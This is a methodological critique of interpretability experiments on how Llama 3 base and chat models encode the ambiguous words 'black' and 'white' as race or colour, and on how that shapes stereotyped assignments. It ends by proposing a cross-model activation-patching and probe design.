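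| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "black" and "white", introduced as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

The chat model's scores make sense. On assignment prompts, the ambiguous words score almost exactly as they do when introduced as colours, and the names score as strongly racial. On agreement prompts, the ambiguous words score near zero. Some of those prompts mention "white people" and "black people", though, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

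The base model's six scores all lie between −0.051 and −0.022, whether the source is a name or an explicit colour. Sun and colleagues read these scores as awareness of both meanings, with a slight leaning towards race, but a measure that barely distinguishes DeShawn from a colour can't show how the model interprets an ambiguous word. The base model may be unable to answer a multiple-choice question about an inserted activation.

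Rescaling makes the problem plain. Put the names at 0 and the explicit colours at 1:

position = (score − score for names) / (score for colours − score for names)

On assignment prompts, the ratio for ambiguous words is 0.533/0.534, or almost 1, in the chat model and 0.016/0.016, or 1, in the base model. Taken literally, these ratios mean that both models read the words as colours and that tuning changed nothing. But the base model's ratio is useless as a measurement, because a change of 0.01 in any score would change it greatly, so it is no better evidence for the claimed difference than against it.

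The claim gets more support from an open-ended test in which Sun and colleagues had the models describe the inserted activations in words. On assignment prompts, an average of 96.4 of the base model's descriptions concerned race, compared with 24.8 of the chat model's. The base model's average rose to 129.6 on agreement prompts, so this measure does respond to context. However, each model again described only its own activations. The chat model's lower number could therefore come from how it describes activations and not from the activations themselves, because a model trained to be careful about race may avoid the subject.

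### Putting race back into the early layers

To test the proposed cause, Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the same words' activations in assignment prompts, in ten consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Stereotyped assignments fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. Replacing activations in layers 5 to 14 reduced the rate from 100% to 75% for negative words, from 100% to 82.5% for guilt and from 90% to 70% for weapons. Replacing them after layer 18 had little effect. The 71.2% average seems to combine the best ten-layer window for each category, since the lowest rate for weapons was 57.5%. The rate for each category comes from only 40 prompts.

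An effect in the early layers is consistent with an upstream change, since the model has to process a word's meaning before later layers can respond to it. But the experiment lacks a control for disruption. The rate started at 97.3%, so it had almost no room to rise, and disrupting the model's processing of the two words would push it towards 50%. The replacement moved the rate 55% of the way there. Inserting activations from "Color: black and white" at the same layers would disrupt the model about as much without adding race. If the rate stayed near 97%, the racial meaning must have caused the original fall.

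Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training adapters on 431 examples that treat ambiguous uses of the words as racial reduced the rate to 42.3% when the adapters were in layers 1 to 20, and to 58.7% when they were in the last 12 layers. The early group had more layers, and the examples also trained the model to write about racial disparities. The results show that fine-tuning can change the behaviour, but they provide little information about how ordinary post-training produced it.

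A more serious difficulty is that the contrast between explicit and implicit prompts comes from the 70B models, while the race-blind scores and the interventions come from the 8B ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes. If recognizing race reliably made that model suppress stereotypes, its agreement should have been low. The 8B results may still describe how the model processes the two words, but they can't explain the contrast between explicit and implicit prompts, because the 8B model doesn't show it.

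### A patch that would separate the readings

The key change to the design is to have each model read the other's activations as well as its own. This gives four scores for each source prompt, one for each pairing of donor (the model that produced the activation) and reader (the model that interprets it). If the chat model reads the base model's activation for "black" as a colour just as often as its own, the difference between the models' original scores came from the readers. If it reads the base model's activation as race more often than its own, tuning changed the activation.

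The sources should include unambiguous uses of the same two words, such as "Voters, black and white" and "Paint, black and white". The word that settles the meaning has to come first, because a token's activations can't depend on later tokens. These sources replace the names as the ends of the scale, and a reader that can't distinguish them has to be left out. They also test whether the two models' activations are compatible. The chat model should identify race from the base model's activations on the "Voters" prompts before anyone trusts its output on the ambiguous ones.

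A reader might still favour "color" whenever both meanings are present. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how likely a model is to output "race". The researcher would train a probe in each model to separate the two unambiguous uses, on prompts with many different opening words, and then apply it to the ambiguous prompts.

The last step is a causal test. Both models read the same assignment prompt, and the researcher copies the base model's activations for "black" and "white" into the chat model's early layers. The 70B pair is the right one to use because it shows the behaviour that needs explaining.

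| Result | Tuning removed the racial meaning | Both models read the words as colours | Both models keep both meanings, but the chat reader favours "color" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reader on base activations | More racial than on its own | Same as on its own | Same as on its own |
| Base model's probe | Between race and colour | Colour | Between race and colour |
| Chat model's probe | Colour | Colour | Between race and colour |
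| Stereotyped assignments after copying base into chat | Fewer | No change | No change |

Only the first column supports upstream change. The last row is evidence only if a random shift of the same size leaves the rate near its original level and activations from the "Voters" prompts lower it. If the "Voters" activations have no effect in the 70B model, recognizing race doesn't trigger suppression in that model, and the proposed mechanism fails regardless of what the base model represents.

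Copying the chat model's more colour-like activations into the base model tests another part of the account. The base model should have no suppression to bypass, so its assignments should stay roughly the same. If they become more stereotyped instead, the chat model's activations carry a stronger association of their own, and the loss of a trigger doesn't fully explain the chat model's assignments.
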